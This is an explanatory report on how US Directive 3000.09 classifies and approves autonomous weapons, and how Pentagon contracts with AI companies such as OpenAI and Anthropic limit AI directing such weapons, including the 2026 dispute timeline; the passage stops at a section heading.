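# Contract limits on AI directing autonomous weapons in US defence: how they are written, read and checked

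## Background: autonomous weapons, the Pentagon's AI contracts and the terms used

An autonomous weapon, once a person has switched it on, finds and attacks targets without anyone approving each attack. The United States has had such weapons for decades, mostly to protect ships and bases against incoming fire, and its military has had a written policy on them since 2012. In 2025 the US Department of Defense (the Department, also called the Department of War since September of that year) began signing large agreements for a different technology, the general-purpose AI models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. By February 2026 the Department had broken with one supplier, Anthropic, which wanted its contract to rule out fully autonomous weapons. Another supplier, OpenAI, signed a contract with a clause on using AI to direct such weapons and published part of the text.

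The clause is one sentence long, but understanding what it permits requires some knowledge of weapons and more knowledge of how the US government buys software.

### What makes a weapon autonomous

The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the US Navy has carried on its ships since 1980, is an example of the older, defensive kind of autonomous weapon. A missile skimming the sea toward a ship leaves the crew seconds to react. In the gun's automatic mode, the radar picks up the missile, a computer works out whether it threatens the ship, and the gun fires if it does. Sailors supervise the gun and can stop it, but they do not approve each burst.

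A loitering munition is a drone with a warhead that circles over an area until a target appears, then dives into it. The Israeli Harpy, which dates from the early 1990s, homes in on radar emissions from enemy air defences. Its crew chooses when and where to launch it, and the munition selects which radar to attack. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a 2026 analysis on the national security law site Just Security, classes the Harpy as arguably autonomous under the Department's definition. The American Switchblade 600 is also a loitering munition, but operators largely piloted its earlier versions, giving up control only for the final dive onto a target they had already picked.

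The Department's policy, Directive 3000.09, classifies weapons by who selects the target, so a weapon's shape and the sophistication of its software matter little. The version in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) has three classes. A semi-autonomous weapon system is intended only to engage individual targets, or specific target groups, that an operator has selected. An operator-supervised autonomous weapon system selects and engages targets itself, but an operator can step in and stop it before the damage becomes unacceptable. An autonomous weapon system is any weapon that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". The last class includes the second, so the Phalanx in automatic mode is an autonomous weapon even with a sailor watching it.

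Journalists and company executives more often talk about a "loop". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), written for members of Congress, describes a human as "in the loop" of a semi-autonomous weapon, "on the loop" of an operator-supervised one, and "out of the loop" of a fully autonomous one. These phrases match the directive's categories only approximately, and its definitions use none of them, so a drafter is safer with the directive's terms.

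US policy does not ban autonomous weapons, although the Congressional Research Service notes that a number of news reports have said it does. The policy requires that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a standard the directive does not define. Senior officials must also approve some autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding (the senior review). The standard does not require a human in the loop. An officer who assesses the situation and decides to launch a weapon that then operates alone may have exercised all the judgment the policy requires.

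The same hardware can also change class depending on how it is used. Anduril, a US defence company, sells the Altius, a drone that can carry out a whole mission without help, and has marketed it with an operator "on the loop". But in a 2023 interview cited by Just Security, Anduril's chief executive described an operator who makes the final decision on every engagement. Used that way, the drone is semi-autonomous, though it is capable of more, and it stays semi-autonomous partly because of orders and settings.

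### Where a language model fits

The software inside a weapon like the Harpy only compares sensor signals with the kind of target it has to find and steers the weapon. It runs on the weapon because an enemy may jam the radio link and because it has to respond in fractions of a second.

A general-purpose language model is a much larger program, trained on enormous quantities of text to answer almost any request in text. It can summarise an intercepted message, write code or compare plans, and increasingly it works as an agent, carrying out a chain of steps with other software. The largest models run in data centres, and users reach them over a network. Running a model on the weapon or another local device instead is called edge deployment. The difference matters in contracts. OpenAI, for example, cites the cloud-only terms of its agreement as one reason its models cannot power autonomous weapons.

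The publicly known military uses of these models are mostly staff work. *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, lists intelligence analysis, modelling and simulation, operational planning and cyber operations. As of April 2026, there was no public evidence that the Department had put any frontier model (one of the most capable general-purpose models) in an autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026).

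But staff work can come very close to the use of force. Claude, Anthropic's model, runs on classified networks within Maven Smart System, which is made by the software company Palantir. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) cites Washington Post reporting that Claude has generated proposed targets in Maven for the campaign in Iran. The Department of War (2026) memorandum on AI strategy, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed in January, includes a project to develop AI agents for battle management "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence from finding a target to striking it.

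The directive defines a weapon system and its operator, and a model in a data centre that ranks targets for many different weapons is neither. The 2023 text drops the word "human" before "operator", as Human Rights Watch (2023) noticed, but the glossary still defines an operator as a person, so the model could hardly count as one. The contract itself therefore has to specify whether such a model "directs" a weapon.

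### How the Department buys AI models

The first of the agreements at issue came in June 2025, when the Department awarded OpenAI an agreement to develop prototypes for what Breaking Defense (2025) described as both back-office functions and frontline warfighting. On 14 July the Department's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each with a ceiling of $200 million. The CDAO (2025) said the awards were to develop "agentic AI workflows across a variety of mission areas".

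A ceiling is the most the Department may spend, and the sum it commits can be far smaller. The June notice, reproduced by the contract database HigherGov, lists OpenAI's agreement at $200,000,000, with $1,999,998, or about one percent, obligated at signing. At the end of March 2026 the database still showed about $2 million in obligations, and the end date had moved from June 2026 to June 2027. The smaller figure is the better starting point for judging how much leverage either side had.

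All four awards were "other transaction" agreements rather than ordinary procurement contracts, and this difference affects nearly everything a supplier can enforce.

A procurement contract falls under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main rulebook for purchasing, which supplies standard clauses. It also normally falls under the Contract Disputes Act. A supplier that believes the government has broken the contract must usually keep performing the contract and claim later, and any remedy is usually money.

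An other transaction is an agreement outside that rulebook for research, prototypes or certain kinds of production. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, explains in Washington Technology's *What rights do AI companies have in government contracts?* (2026) that its terms are whatever the parties negotiate. The Department can therefore obtain broad rights of use, and a supplier can add restrictions. The Contract Disputes Act does not apply, so a supplier has a disputes procedure or a right to terminate only if it negotiated one.

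The type of agreement also determines how a usage policy, the supplier's own rules on what customers may do with its model, comes to bind the Department. A policy on a company's website has no such force by itself. There are several ways in:

- When an agency buys commercial software on commercial terms, the supplier's standard terms are the starting point, usage policy included. The government can ask for wider rights, but the supplier has to agree and may want more money.
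- When the AI arrives as an addition to software the agency already licenses, as with Microsoft Copilot, the terms of the existing licence apply, and changing them means reopening the whole deal.
- When an agency orders from the General Services Administration's schedule, a catalogue of pre-negotiated government-wide agreements, it takes the terms that administration accepted and can do little to alter them.
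- In a fully negotiated procurement or an other transaction, the policy counts if the parties write it in.

By its own account, OpenAI used the last route in 2025. TechSpot's *OpenAI lands $200 million Pentagon contract to develop AI for national security* reported that the company said the agreement required the Department to comply with OpenAI's usage policies. Those policies still forbade using its technology to develop weapons, though OpenAI had deleted an earlier ban on "military and warfare" uses.

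When the Department gets a model through another company, as it gets Claude through Palantir, the restrictions may be in a commercial agreement between the developer and that company. The developer's own contract with the Department may not govern how the Department uses the model in the field.

In January 2026 Hegseth set out to end this variety with a memorandum calling for models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". It gave officials 180 days, until 8 July, to put standard "any lawful use" language into every Department contract for AI services. An any-lawful-use clause lets the Department use the model for any purpose the law permits, whatever the supplier's policy. Anthropic refused to give up two exceptions, for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth responded by ordering a supply chain risk designation, a formal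 finding that lets the Department exclude a supplier from its contracts on security grounds.

News coverage of the break often treated red lines and the safety stack as if they were contract terms. A red line is a supplier's public statement of a use it will not allow, and the prohibition in the contract may be narrower. OpenAI's red line, for instance, rules out any use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons systems, but its published clause prohibits this only where law or policy requires human control. The safety stack is the set of technical safeguards around a model, such as trained refusals and classifiers (smaller programs that screen requests). It can block a use that the contract permits or let through one that it forbids.

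### Why most of the text is not public

No general rule requires the Department to publish its contracts. For large awards, it issues a short notice with the parties, the amount and a brief description of the purpose. Anyone can request the full contract under the Freedom of Information Act, but agencies can withhold classified material and confidential business information, and an agreement to run AI on classified networks is likely to contain both.

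Outsiders have only what one party chose to release. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) reproduces two paragraphs that the company calls "the relevant language", plus two provisions on surveillance added on 2 March after public criticism. OpenAI did not identify the type of agreement, as Tillipman observed, so it is unclear which of the rules above apply. The released text also does not include the procedures for termination and disputes, or any provision on what happens when the safety stack blocks a lawful request. Anthropic's position is known mainly from Amodei's statement that its contracts had never included the two disputed uses. The Department has since signed agreements with seven companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google and OpenAI, according to PYMNTS's *Pentagon Links With 7 AI Giants After Anthropic Dispute*.

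### Main dates

The policy behind these contracts is also changing. In June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the Department 90 days to update Directive 3000.09. He also told agencies to ensure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can disable or degrade an AI system the military depends on. Days later a Senate committee approved a draft defence bill that would write the directive's review process into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Earlier defence acts required notices and reports to Congress on the subject.

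- 21 November 2012: the Department issues Directive 3000.09.
- 25 January 2023: the Department reissues it, in the version that OpenAI's contract cites.
- 16 June 2025: OpenAI's prototype agreement begins.
- 14 July 2025: the CDAO announces the awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.
- 9 January 2026: Hegseth orders any-lawful-use language in AI contracts.
- 27 February 2026: Trump tells federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, Hegseth orders the supply chain risk designation, and OpenAI reaches its agreement for classified networks.
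- 9 March 2026: Anthropic sues. A district court grants it a preliminary injunction on 26 March, and on 8 April a federal appeals court denies its request for a stay.
- 5 June 2026: Trump signs NSPM-11, which makes the directive's update due by 3 September.
- 10 June 2026: the Senate Armed Services Committee finishes its draft of the defence bill for fiscal year 2027.

### Questions to put to a clause

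Anyone drafting such a limit, or judging whether the parties are keeping to one, needs answers to the following questions, preferably in this order.

1. Which class does the weapon belong to, and who has to approve it?
2. Does the supplier set the limit, or does the contract defer to existing law and policy?
3. What do the published words forbid, and on what conditions?
4. Which uses of a model count as directing a weapon, given that it may only propose or rank targets?
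5. Which other high-stakes decisions need a human, and what does that person have to do for it to count as approval?
6. What testing must the system pass before the Department fields it?
7. Who can see how the Department uses the model after delivery?
8. What happens if the policy changes, or if one side breaks the terms?
9. Would a statute do the job better than a contract?

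## Classifying and approving a weapon system under Directive 3000.09

An official who wants to develop or field a weapon with some autonomy must decide whether Directive 3000.09 covers it, which class it belongs to and whether it needs the senior review. Anyone reading an AI contract must take the same steps, because the definition of "autonomous weapons" determines which systems a limit on them covers. The 2023 text is the relevant one because OpenAI's contract cites it, although President Trump ordered an update in June 2026.

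### Whether the directive applies

The directive covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems from design to use, and applies to both lethal and non-lethal force. It binds only the Department. Human Rights Watch points out that it does not apply to law enforcement, border control or the Central Intelligence Agency, which has played an active role in the use of armed drones.

In paragraph 1.1.b the Department of Defense excludes:

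- autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities
- unarmed platforms, with or without a crew
- unguided munitions
- munitions that an operator steers by hand, for instance by laser or wire
- mines
- unexploded ordnance
- autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems

The last item is new. The list in the Department of Defense's 2012 text stopped at unexploded ordnance.

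For a language model, the definition of a weapon system matters most. A model in a data centre that ranks targets for a planning staff is not a weapon system on the ordinary reading, so it has no class under the directive, needs no senior review, and is not subject to the standard of appropriate levels of human judgment. If the staff uses the model to break into an enemy network, the cyber exclusion also applies.

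Whether the directive covers targeting software is open to some argument. The directive takes its definition of "weapon system" from the Department's dictionary of military terms, and an official could treat software that feeds targets to one particular missile as part of that missile system. The glossary also lists proposing targets to operators and prioritising selected ones among the tasks a semi-autonomous weapon may automate. A model in a planning cell can do both tasks for dozens of weapons at once. The directive therefore governs these tasks when a manufacturer builds them into a weapon, but probably not when they run on a server. Just Security finds it unclear where AI agents that plan and carry out several steps would fall, and wants the update to settle this.

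The law of war still applies to the people who use such a model. In its *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020), a submission on the international rules for these weapons, the United States accepted that relying on a machine's assessment of a target must be consistent with the decision-maker's duty to reduce harm to civilians. Meeting that duty depends partly on how often the machine mistakes civilian objects for military ones, and on whether the person weighs its assessment properly against other intelligence. These duties fall on the commander and do not subject the model to the directive's approval process.

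### Which class the weapon belongs to

A weapon system's class depends on who selects the target. The 2023 glossary defines target selection as the identification of a target, or a specific group of targets, for engagement. The 2012 definition was the "determination" that a target "is to be engaged", which more clearly describes a decision. The newer wording slightly strengthens the argument that software selects a target when it picks one out for attack, before anyone has approved the attack.

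A semi-autonomous weapon may search for, track, identify, propose and prioritise targets, choose when to fire and home in on them, as long as an operator decides which targets or target groups to engage. Missiles that lock on after launch also qualify, though nobody confirms the target when they lock on. Their crews rely on tactics and procedures "to maximize the probability" that the seeker, once on, will find only the targets they chose, so a weapon can be classed as semi-autonomous despite some chance that it finds something else.

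In *A human touch* (2016), the legal scholar Dan Saxon called the division between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons increasingly "a distinction without a difference". His example was a long-range anti-ship missile that the United States classed as semi-autonomous, although it can fly hundreds of miles after release, then identify and destroy a target without human oversight.

The 2023 directive clarifies one part of the distinction between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. The 2012 version let a semi-autonomous weapon engage "specific target groups" without defining the phrase. The glossary now defines such a group as a discrete one, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, and excludes a general class or a specific type of target, such as one model of tank. Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the 2012 directive, considers this the most significant clarification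 in the 2023 text (Scharre (2023), a line-by-line commentary in *NOTEWORTHY*). Without it, an officer could have called every tank of one model a group, and a drone that searched for and attacked them would have counted as semi-autonomous.

The two main definitions overlap. An autonomous weapon "can" select and engage targets without further intervention, while a semi-autonomous weapon "is intended" to engage only targets an operator has selected. A drone that can choose its own targets fits both definitions if the Department intends to use it only with an operator choosing them. The approval rules resolve this overlap according to how the Department intends to use the weapon.

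The United States told the United Nations in 2024 that its definitions concern what people use a machine for and do not depend on how sophisticated the machine's reasoning is, since technical criteria may become obsolete.

### The four exemptions from senior review

Paragraph 1.2.d exempts four kinds of use.

| Exempt weapon | Permitted targets | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous weapon | People or equipment | It has no mode in which the Department intends it to work as an autonomous weapon |
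| Operator-supervised autonomous weapon defending a staffed installation or crewed platform | Equipment only | Local defence against attacks that come too fast or in too great numbers |
| Operator-supervised autonomous weapon defending an uncrewed vehicle or vessel | Equipment only | The vehicle or vessel is on operational deployment |
| Autonomous weapon using non-lethal, non-kinetic force | Equipment only | It follows the Department's policy on non-lethal weapons |

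The Phalanx gun fits the second row. The 2012 text gave some forms of electronic attack as an example of the fourth.

The 2023 version of the directive widened the defensive exemptions. The 2012 version required the people supervising the weapon to be on the base or ship it defended, where, as Scharre notes, they could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The 2023 version also allows "networked defense" supervised from elsewhere. According to Breaking Defense, if the network fails, the remote supervisor can neither see nor give orders, nobody is on site, and the weapon may still fire. That could save lives if an enemy jams the network just before a missile attack, but it could also lead to deaths if the weapon malfunctions. Patriot air-defence launchers fired in error in 2003.

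The exemption for uncrewed vehicles is new, and it lacks the condition that the attack be fast or overwhelming. Zachary Kallenborn, a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that the word "defending" was "doing a ton of work". He said a robot dog carrying supplies through enemy territory could have an autonomous cannon to defend itself without any senior review. He said it could also fight a tank formation it happened to meet, provided it did not target people, but the tanks would probably have people in them.

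The first exemption in the 2012 text required a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform to be designed so that, if it lost communications, it would not select and engage targets that an authorised person had not already selected. The 2023 text omits this rule but has a more general requirement that a weapon unable to complete an engagement within the limits its commander and operator intended must break off or obtain more input from the operator. A drafter who wants a specific rule for lost communications has to write it into the contract.

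An exempt weapon still needs testing, a legal review and the usual purchasing approvals. The Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment must also ensure that the Department's purchasing guidance requires officials to document why a weapon is exempt, before formal development and again before fielding. Scharre compares this requirement, which the 2012 process lacked, to adding a box to tick. A supplier who wants to know how the Department classifies a weapon should ask for that documentation.

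### The senior review and the waiver

The directive has a flow chart for deciding whether a weapon needs the review. It asks, in order:

1. Does an earlier senior review already cover the weapon, or does the Department intend to use it only as a semi-autonomous weapon?
2. Is it an operator-supervised weapon that attacks equipment, in defence of crewed platforms or staffed installations against fast or massed attacks?
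3. Is it an operator-supervised weapon that attacks equipment, in defence of uncrewed vehicles or vessels?
4. Does it use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, and only against equipment?

A yes at any step sends the weapon into the normal acquisition process. Four noes send it to senior review.

Three officials have to approve the weapon before formal development: the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon needs a second approval before fielding, when the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replaces the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. A working group of officials, lawyers and military staff supports them. It also advises any part of the Department that asks whether its weapon needs the review, but does not make the decision.

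At the first stage, the three officials check, among other things, that the design lets people exercise appropriate levels of judgment, that the weapon will keep to the time and area its commander intends, and that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets. They also need test plans and a preliminary legal review. By the second stage, someone must have demonstrated that the weapon works as designed. Operators must also be trained, a full legal review complete and monitoring in place.

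The directive does not limit research, experiments or prototypes before formal development begins, according to Michael Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote it (Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, lists the contrary belief as one of three myths). Formal development begins at Milestone B in major programmes and after the preliminary design review in smaller ones. A company can therefore build and demonstrate an autonomous weapon before any of the senior officials has approved it. But "fielding" means making a weapon available for operational use by any route, including prototyping efforts, so a prototype is still subject to review once troops have it for real operations.

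An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected enemy countermeasures change so substantially that the approval no longer covers it. A new review could therefore be needed if an AI supplier replaces the model inside the weapon, though the directive gives no measure of "substantially".

Nobody outside the Department knows how often it has used the process. In 2019 a spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. When the question came up again at a briefing in January 2023, an official told campaigners that he could not comment on individual weapons. Just Security interprets the directive to mean that the military does not currently authorise offensive fully autonomous weapons, and says it knows of no reports to the contrary. The directive's text alone cannot establish this, because it sets out how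 officials may authorise such a weapon, and they need not publish an approval.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". The 2012 text, on its most natural reading, required the three approving officials to request a waiver together, and it did not allow the legal review to be waived. Under the current text, any one of the under secretaries or the Vice Chairman can make the request, and the waiver paragraph no longer excludes the legal review. That omission has limited effect, because the waiver covers only the senior review and a separate paragraph (2.9.c) still requires the military departments to conduct legal reviews. The testing rules and the human judgment standard also cannot be waived under this provision.

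A section of the U.S. Code (2025), added in December 2025, requires written notice to Congress within 30 days of any waiver under the directive or its successor. The notice must give the reason for the waiver, describe the weapon and estimate how long the waiver will last. It must be unclassified, but the details can go in a classified annex.

### No ban, and no human in the loop

People on both sides of the debate have misread the directive. Lauren Kahn, in *Decoding the Defense Department's Updated Directive on Autonomous Weapons* (2023), recalls that Human Rights Watch called the 2012 version the world's first moratorium on fully autonomous weapons, apparently because it would expire after ten years, but all the Department's directives do. Some leaders inside the Department saw the review as a barrier in practice. Horowitz complains that officials still cite a requirement for a "human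 in the loop", a phrase his office deliberately left out of the text.

The one exception he gives comes from a different policy, the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, which promised to keep a human "in the loop" for actions critical to the president's decisions to start or stop using nuclear weapons.

Scharre reads the directive's rule on time and area to mean that the Department cannot field an autonomous weapon without limits on where and how long it operates. A weapon that nobody could use within the law of war would fail its legal review. But the directive does not forbid a weapon that seeks out and attacks people without anyone approving each attack. Such a weapon needs the senior review or a waiver. A contract that prohibits only what the directive prohibits would also allow it on those terms.

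### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" requires

Under the directive, a weapon's design must make it possible for commanders and operators to apply appropriate levels of human judgment when they use force. This requirement applies only to the design and does not itself require them to exercise that judgment. Under a separate paragraph, the people who authorise, direct or operate the weapon must do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war and the rules of engagement.

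The United States gave its fullest explanation of the phrase in *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), a paper for talks in Geneva under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The paper argued that "appropriate" is flexible because the right amount of human involvement differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of one weapon. Less involvement is sometimes better, as with Phalanx, which can hit an incoming missile faster and more accurately than a human gunner could.

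The same paper distinguishes judgment from control. An operator might control every part of a weapon but use almost no judgment, "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve whatever the machine recommends. Automating routine tasks, however, can give the operator more time to understand the situation. The United States said the standard reflected a deliberate decision to permit weapons programmed to make "decisions" related to targeting.

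Horowitz describes the required judgment as an informed human decision before the use of force, by someone who remains accountable. He imagines an air-to-air missile that uses computer vision to find its own target where communications are jammed. A commander has authorised the attack and an operator has launched the missile, which nobody can now recall. In his view, both people have exercised judgment just as they do with today's radar-guided missiles, and the only difference is a more capable seeker. He is more cautious about an autonomous tank, because situations and targets on the ground vary so much, and he would expect a good deal of human oversight.

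The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), an article by two outside scholars published at West Point, instead takes the standard to mean that people must be able to intervene in and override the weapon's functions when necessary. Parts of the directive support this reading, such as the rule that interfaces give operators clear procedures to deactivate functions. But the glossary treats weapons that an operator can override as only one kind of autonomous weapon, so Horowitz's reading is stronger.

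Human Rights Watch objects that neither version makes clear what an appropriate level is or who decides. It also went through the 2023 changes and found several that weakened the text. An unnamed Pentagon official answered some of these points at the January 2023 briefing, and the answers vary in quality:

- "Shall" became "will" throughout. The official said this followed the Department's style guide, and the guide does tell writers not to use "shall".
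- Several references to "control" disappeared. The official said the word had raised questions about how control differed from judgment, and that it was cleaner to concentrate on judgment. This is consistent with the 2018 paper, but it leaves a reader with only the undefined term.
- An "unintended engagement" used to be force "resulting in damage to" unintended targets and is now force "against" them. Human Rights Watch feared that accidental harm to civilians near a target would no longer count. The official said the aim was to broaden the term. Both versions expressly include unacceptable collateral damage, so the fear seems overdrawn.

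Human Rights Watch also noted that testing once had to "ensure" that weapons worked as expected and now has to provide "sufficient confidence" that they will. Scharre, who views the directive much more favourably, agrees that the new wording is a softer requirement.

The directive partly specifies who decides whether a weapon allows appropriate judgment. For weapons that need the senior review, the three officials verify that the design and training allow it. For the rest, the military departments design the weapon and certify that its operators are trained to exercise that judgment. No one has supplied a test that an outsider could apply, and the Department does not plan to supply one. The Lieber Institute reports that at the Geneva talks in March 2026, the US delegation rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care".

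Pressure can weaken a flexible standard. The Lieber Institute cites accounts from Gaza of Israeli operators who spent about twenty seconds on each target generated by an AI system called Lavender. The system and the rules were Israeli, so this is not evidence of American practice, but it is very close to the reflexive button-pressing that the United States said in 2018 involved little, if any, judgment. Saxon predicted that the growing speed of the technology would eventually make the standard irrelevant. The directive sets neither a minimum time nor a maximum number of approvals per operator, but a contract could set both.

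### A drone with two descriptions

Anduril marketed the Altius drone with an operator "on the loop", but Anduril's chief executive said in an interview that an operator approves each strike. The drone is an armed platform, so the directive applies. Anduril's software lets a group of these drones find targets and coordinate attacks under one person's command. Because the drones do more than intercept attacks on a base or vehicle, the defensive exemptions would not cover their ordinary use.

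The remaining exemption, for semi-autonomous weapons, depends on whether the drone has a mode in which the Department intends it to act autonomously. If the Department plans to use the "on the loop" mode when the enemy jams the radio, the drone needs the senior review, even if operators have personally approved every strike so far. If the Department has documented that it will use the drone only with approval of each strike, the drone is probably exempt. This is uncertain because Scharre states the rule more strictly, saying that a weapon with an autonomous mode must have a review. But the directive refers to modes in which the weapon is "intended" to function autonomously, so a mode that exists in the software but that nobody plans to use may not count.

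Under paragraph 2.12.c, combatant commanders may not employ or modify a weapon outside the exemptions without specific approval, so a commander cannot simply switch the mode on later. Still, a single setting may be the only difference between an exempt weapon and one that three senior officials must approve twice. A contract should therefore name the mode and specify who can enable it and whether the supplier will be told, since neither the brochure nor the interview establishes the drone's class.

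### A tank formation that scatters

Just Security describes a harder case. Aerial reconnaissance finds a formation of enemy tanks, and twenty minutes later a brigade launches a swarm of drones to destroy it. At launch the swarm looks semi-autonomous because an operator has selected a particular formation, which is almost word for word the glossary's example of a specific target group. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. The question is whether the swarm may then search the area for them one by one.

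Someone defending the attack would say that the operator chose those tanks, and they are the same tanks wherever they have gone. This argument works if the drones, or another sensor, have followed each tank since the operator chose it, because the group's members are then still known even though its shape has changed.

It works much less well if the swarm has lost track of the original tanks. A tank moving at 30 kilometres an hour covers 10 kilometres in twenty minutes, so they could be anywhere in a circle of about 300 square kilometres, which may also contain other tanks. If the drones attack any tank of the right model inside that circle, they are choosing targets by type, and the definition says a type is not a specific target group. Drawing a boundary on the map does not solve this, because the operator still selects only an area and a type, leaving the machine to select the individual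 tanks.

The better reading is that the tanks remain a group only while the swarm can tell them from other tanks. Two other sources support this reading. The definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes homing missiles because their crews make it likely that the seeker will detect only the chosen targets, and that likelihood falls as the search area grows. The United States also said in 2018 that an attack on an authorised target can become "unintended" if the facts change significantly between authorisation and attack. Its example was a cease-fire, which is a far bigger change than a formation breaking up, but tanks moving in among houses might be a significant enough change.

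Once the original targets are gone, a swarm approved only as a semi-autonomous weapon has to stop or go back to the operator. If the Department intends the swarm to keep hunting, it counts as an autonomous weapon and needs the senior review before it is fielded. With that approval, the directive would permit the same attack. A commander who orders the destruction of any enemy tank in a given valley for the next half hour may well be exercising appropriate judgment, and on the US view remains responsible for the result. Just Security is less sure that the commander who approved the original targets could be held responsible if the swarm's later attacks broke the law of war.

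The directive does not specify how tightly bounded a group must be or how long a selection lasts, but a contract can. It could provide that an operator's selection lapses after a set number of minutes, or as soon as the system can no longer distinguish the selected targets from others of the same type, whichever comes first. It should also state what the weapon does if the radio link is down when the selection lapses, because the weapon cannot then contact the operator.

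## Choosing who sets the limit: the supplier or the law

Directive 3000.09 allows the Department to field a weapon that selects and attacks its own targets if senior officials approve it. A supplier that wants a stricter rule for its AI model has to negotiate one. In early 2026 the Department, Anthropic and OpenAI each favoured a different approach.

| Approach | What the Department may do | Who decides what is off limits | Main supporter |
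|---|---|---|---|
| Named exception | Anything lawful except the uses on a short list | The supplier, if the Department accepts the list | Anthropic |
| Any-lawful-use clause | Anything lawful | Congress, the courts and the Department | The Department |
| Lawful use with safeguards the supplier keeps | Anything lawful that the supplier's software does not block | The law on paper, and partly the supplier in practice | OpenAI |

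### The January 2026 policy

In his memorandum of 9 January, Hegseth rejects suppliers' usage restrictions and directs the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment to put the any-lawful-use clause into AI contracts. He does this in two sentences, under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism".

The memo does not give the clause's wording, define "lawful" or mention Directive 3000.09. Hegseth objected to usage policies, but apart from rejecting models with ideological "tuning", he did not address the technical safeguards around a model. A supplier could therefore accept the clause and keep those safeguards, as OpenAI did.

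Defense One (2026) took the clause to mean that AI need only meet the legal standard the Department applies to force in general. Other parts of the memo support this reading. Hegseth told the Department of War to treat moving too slowly as a bigger danger than "imperfect alignment". He also created a monthly Barrier Removal Board with authority to waive "non-statutory requirements". Directive 3000.09 is non-statutory and the memo does not exempt it, though the board may have no power over it because the directive has its own waiver procedure.

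*Governance as a "Blocker"*, a commentary on the memo's effect on procurement, argues that any-lawful-use language shifts responsibility for managing risk to the government. If the Department removes the supplier's restrictions, it has to find out for itself where the model is unsafe and stop its staff from using it there.

### The talks with Anthropic

The dispute began before the memo. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, took over the Department's AI work in August 2025 and read the contracts he inherited. He told the online magazine Pirate Wires (2026) that he had found "25 pages of terms and conditions of things I can't do", including planning missile and bomb strikes.

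That autumn the Department and Anthropic discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, which gives the Department's staff access to AI models. The Department wanted Anthropic to drop every usage restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

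At a meeting on 4 December, Michael asked whether Anthropic would let its models help stop hypersonic missiles heading for the United States. The two sides disagree about the answer, and Albergotti (2026) reported both accounts in *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*. People familiar with the administration said Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the Department to check with the company during such an attack. Anthropic called this "patently false" and said that every draft it proposed would have allowed missile defence. Michael later said that 20 people in the room could confirm his account.

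The emails that followed became public through Anthropic's lawsuit. Dellinger (2026), in *Read the Tense Emails Between the Pentagon (Former Uber Exec) and Anthropic*, quotes Michael in January calling Amodei's position "just not workable" and offering "one more chance to align on core principles". Michael also wrote that there was "no distinction in our world" between defensive and offensive weapons. Amodei sent a detailed proposal on 15 January, writing that it came from Anthropic's knowledge of how its models fail and that he was not second-guessing how the Department conducts operations.

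Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By Anthropic's account, which the government did not dispute in court, he praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable". He also said that the Department had many other vendors and that none would ever hold a veto over it. He then gave Anthropic until about 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might obtain Claude without the restrictions by using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply national defence needs. Amodei called the two threats contradictory, since one treated Claude as a danger and the other as essential.

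The Department sent new contract language before the deadline, and Amodei replied that it seemed to "completely remove our redlines". He refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. on the 27th, before the deadline, President Trump ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the designation a little over an hour later. The district court ruled for Anthropic in August, but an appeals court upheld the company's exclusion in September, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

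The deal may have collapsed over the analysis of bulk data on Americans rather than over weapons. Briefly's *Inside Anthropic's Killer-Robot Dispute With the Pentagon* reports this and reproduces extracts from an article in The Atlantic. That account is secondhand, but on 4 March, a day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft and wrote "I think we are very close here". The two sides may have been closer to agreeing on weapons than either acknowledged in public.

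### The Department's case for any lawful use

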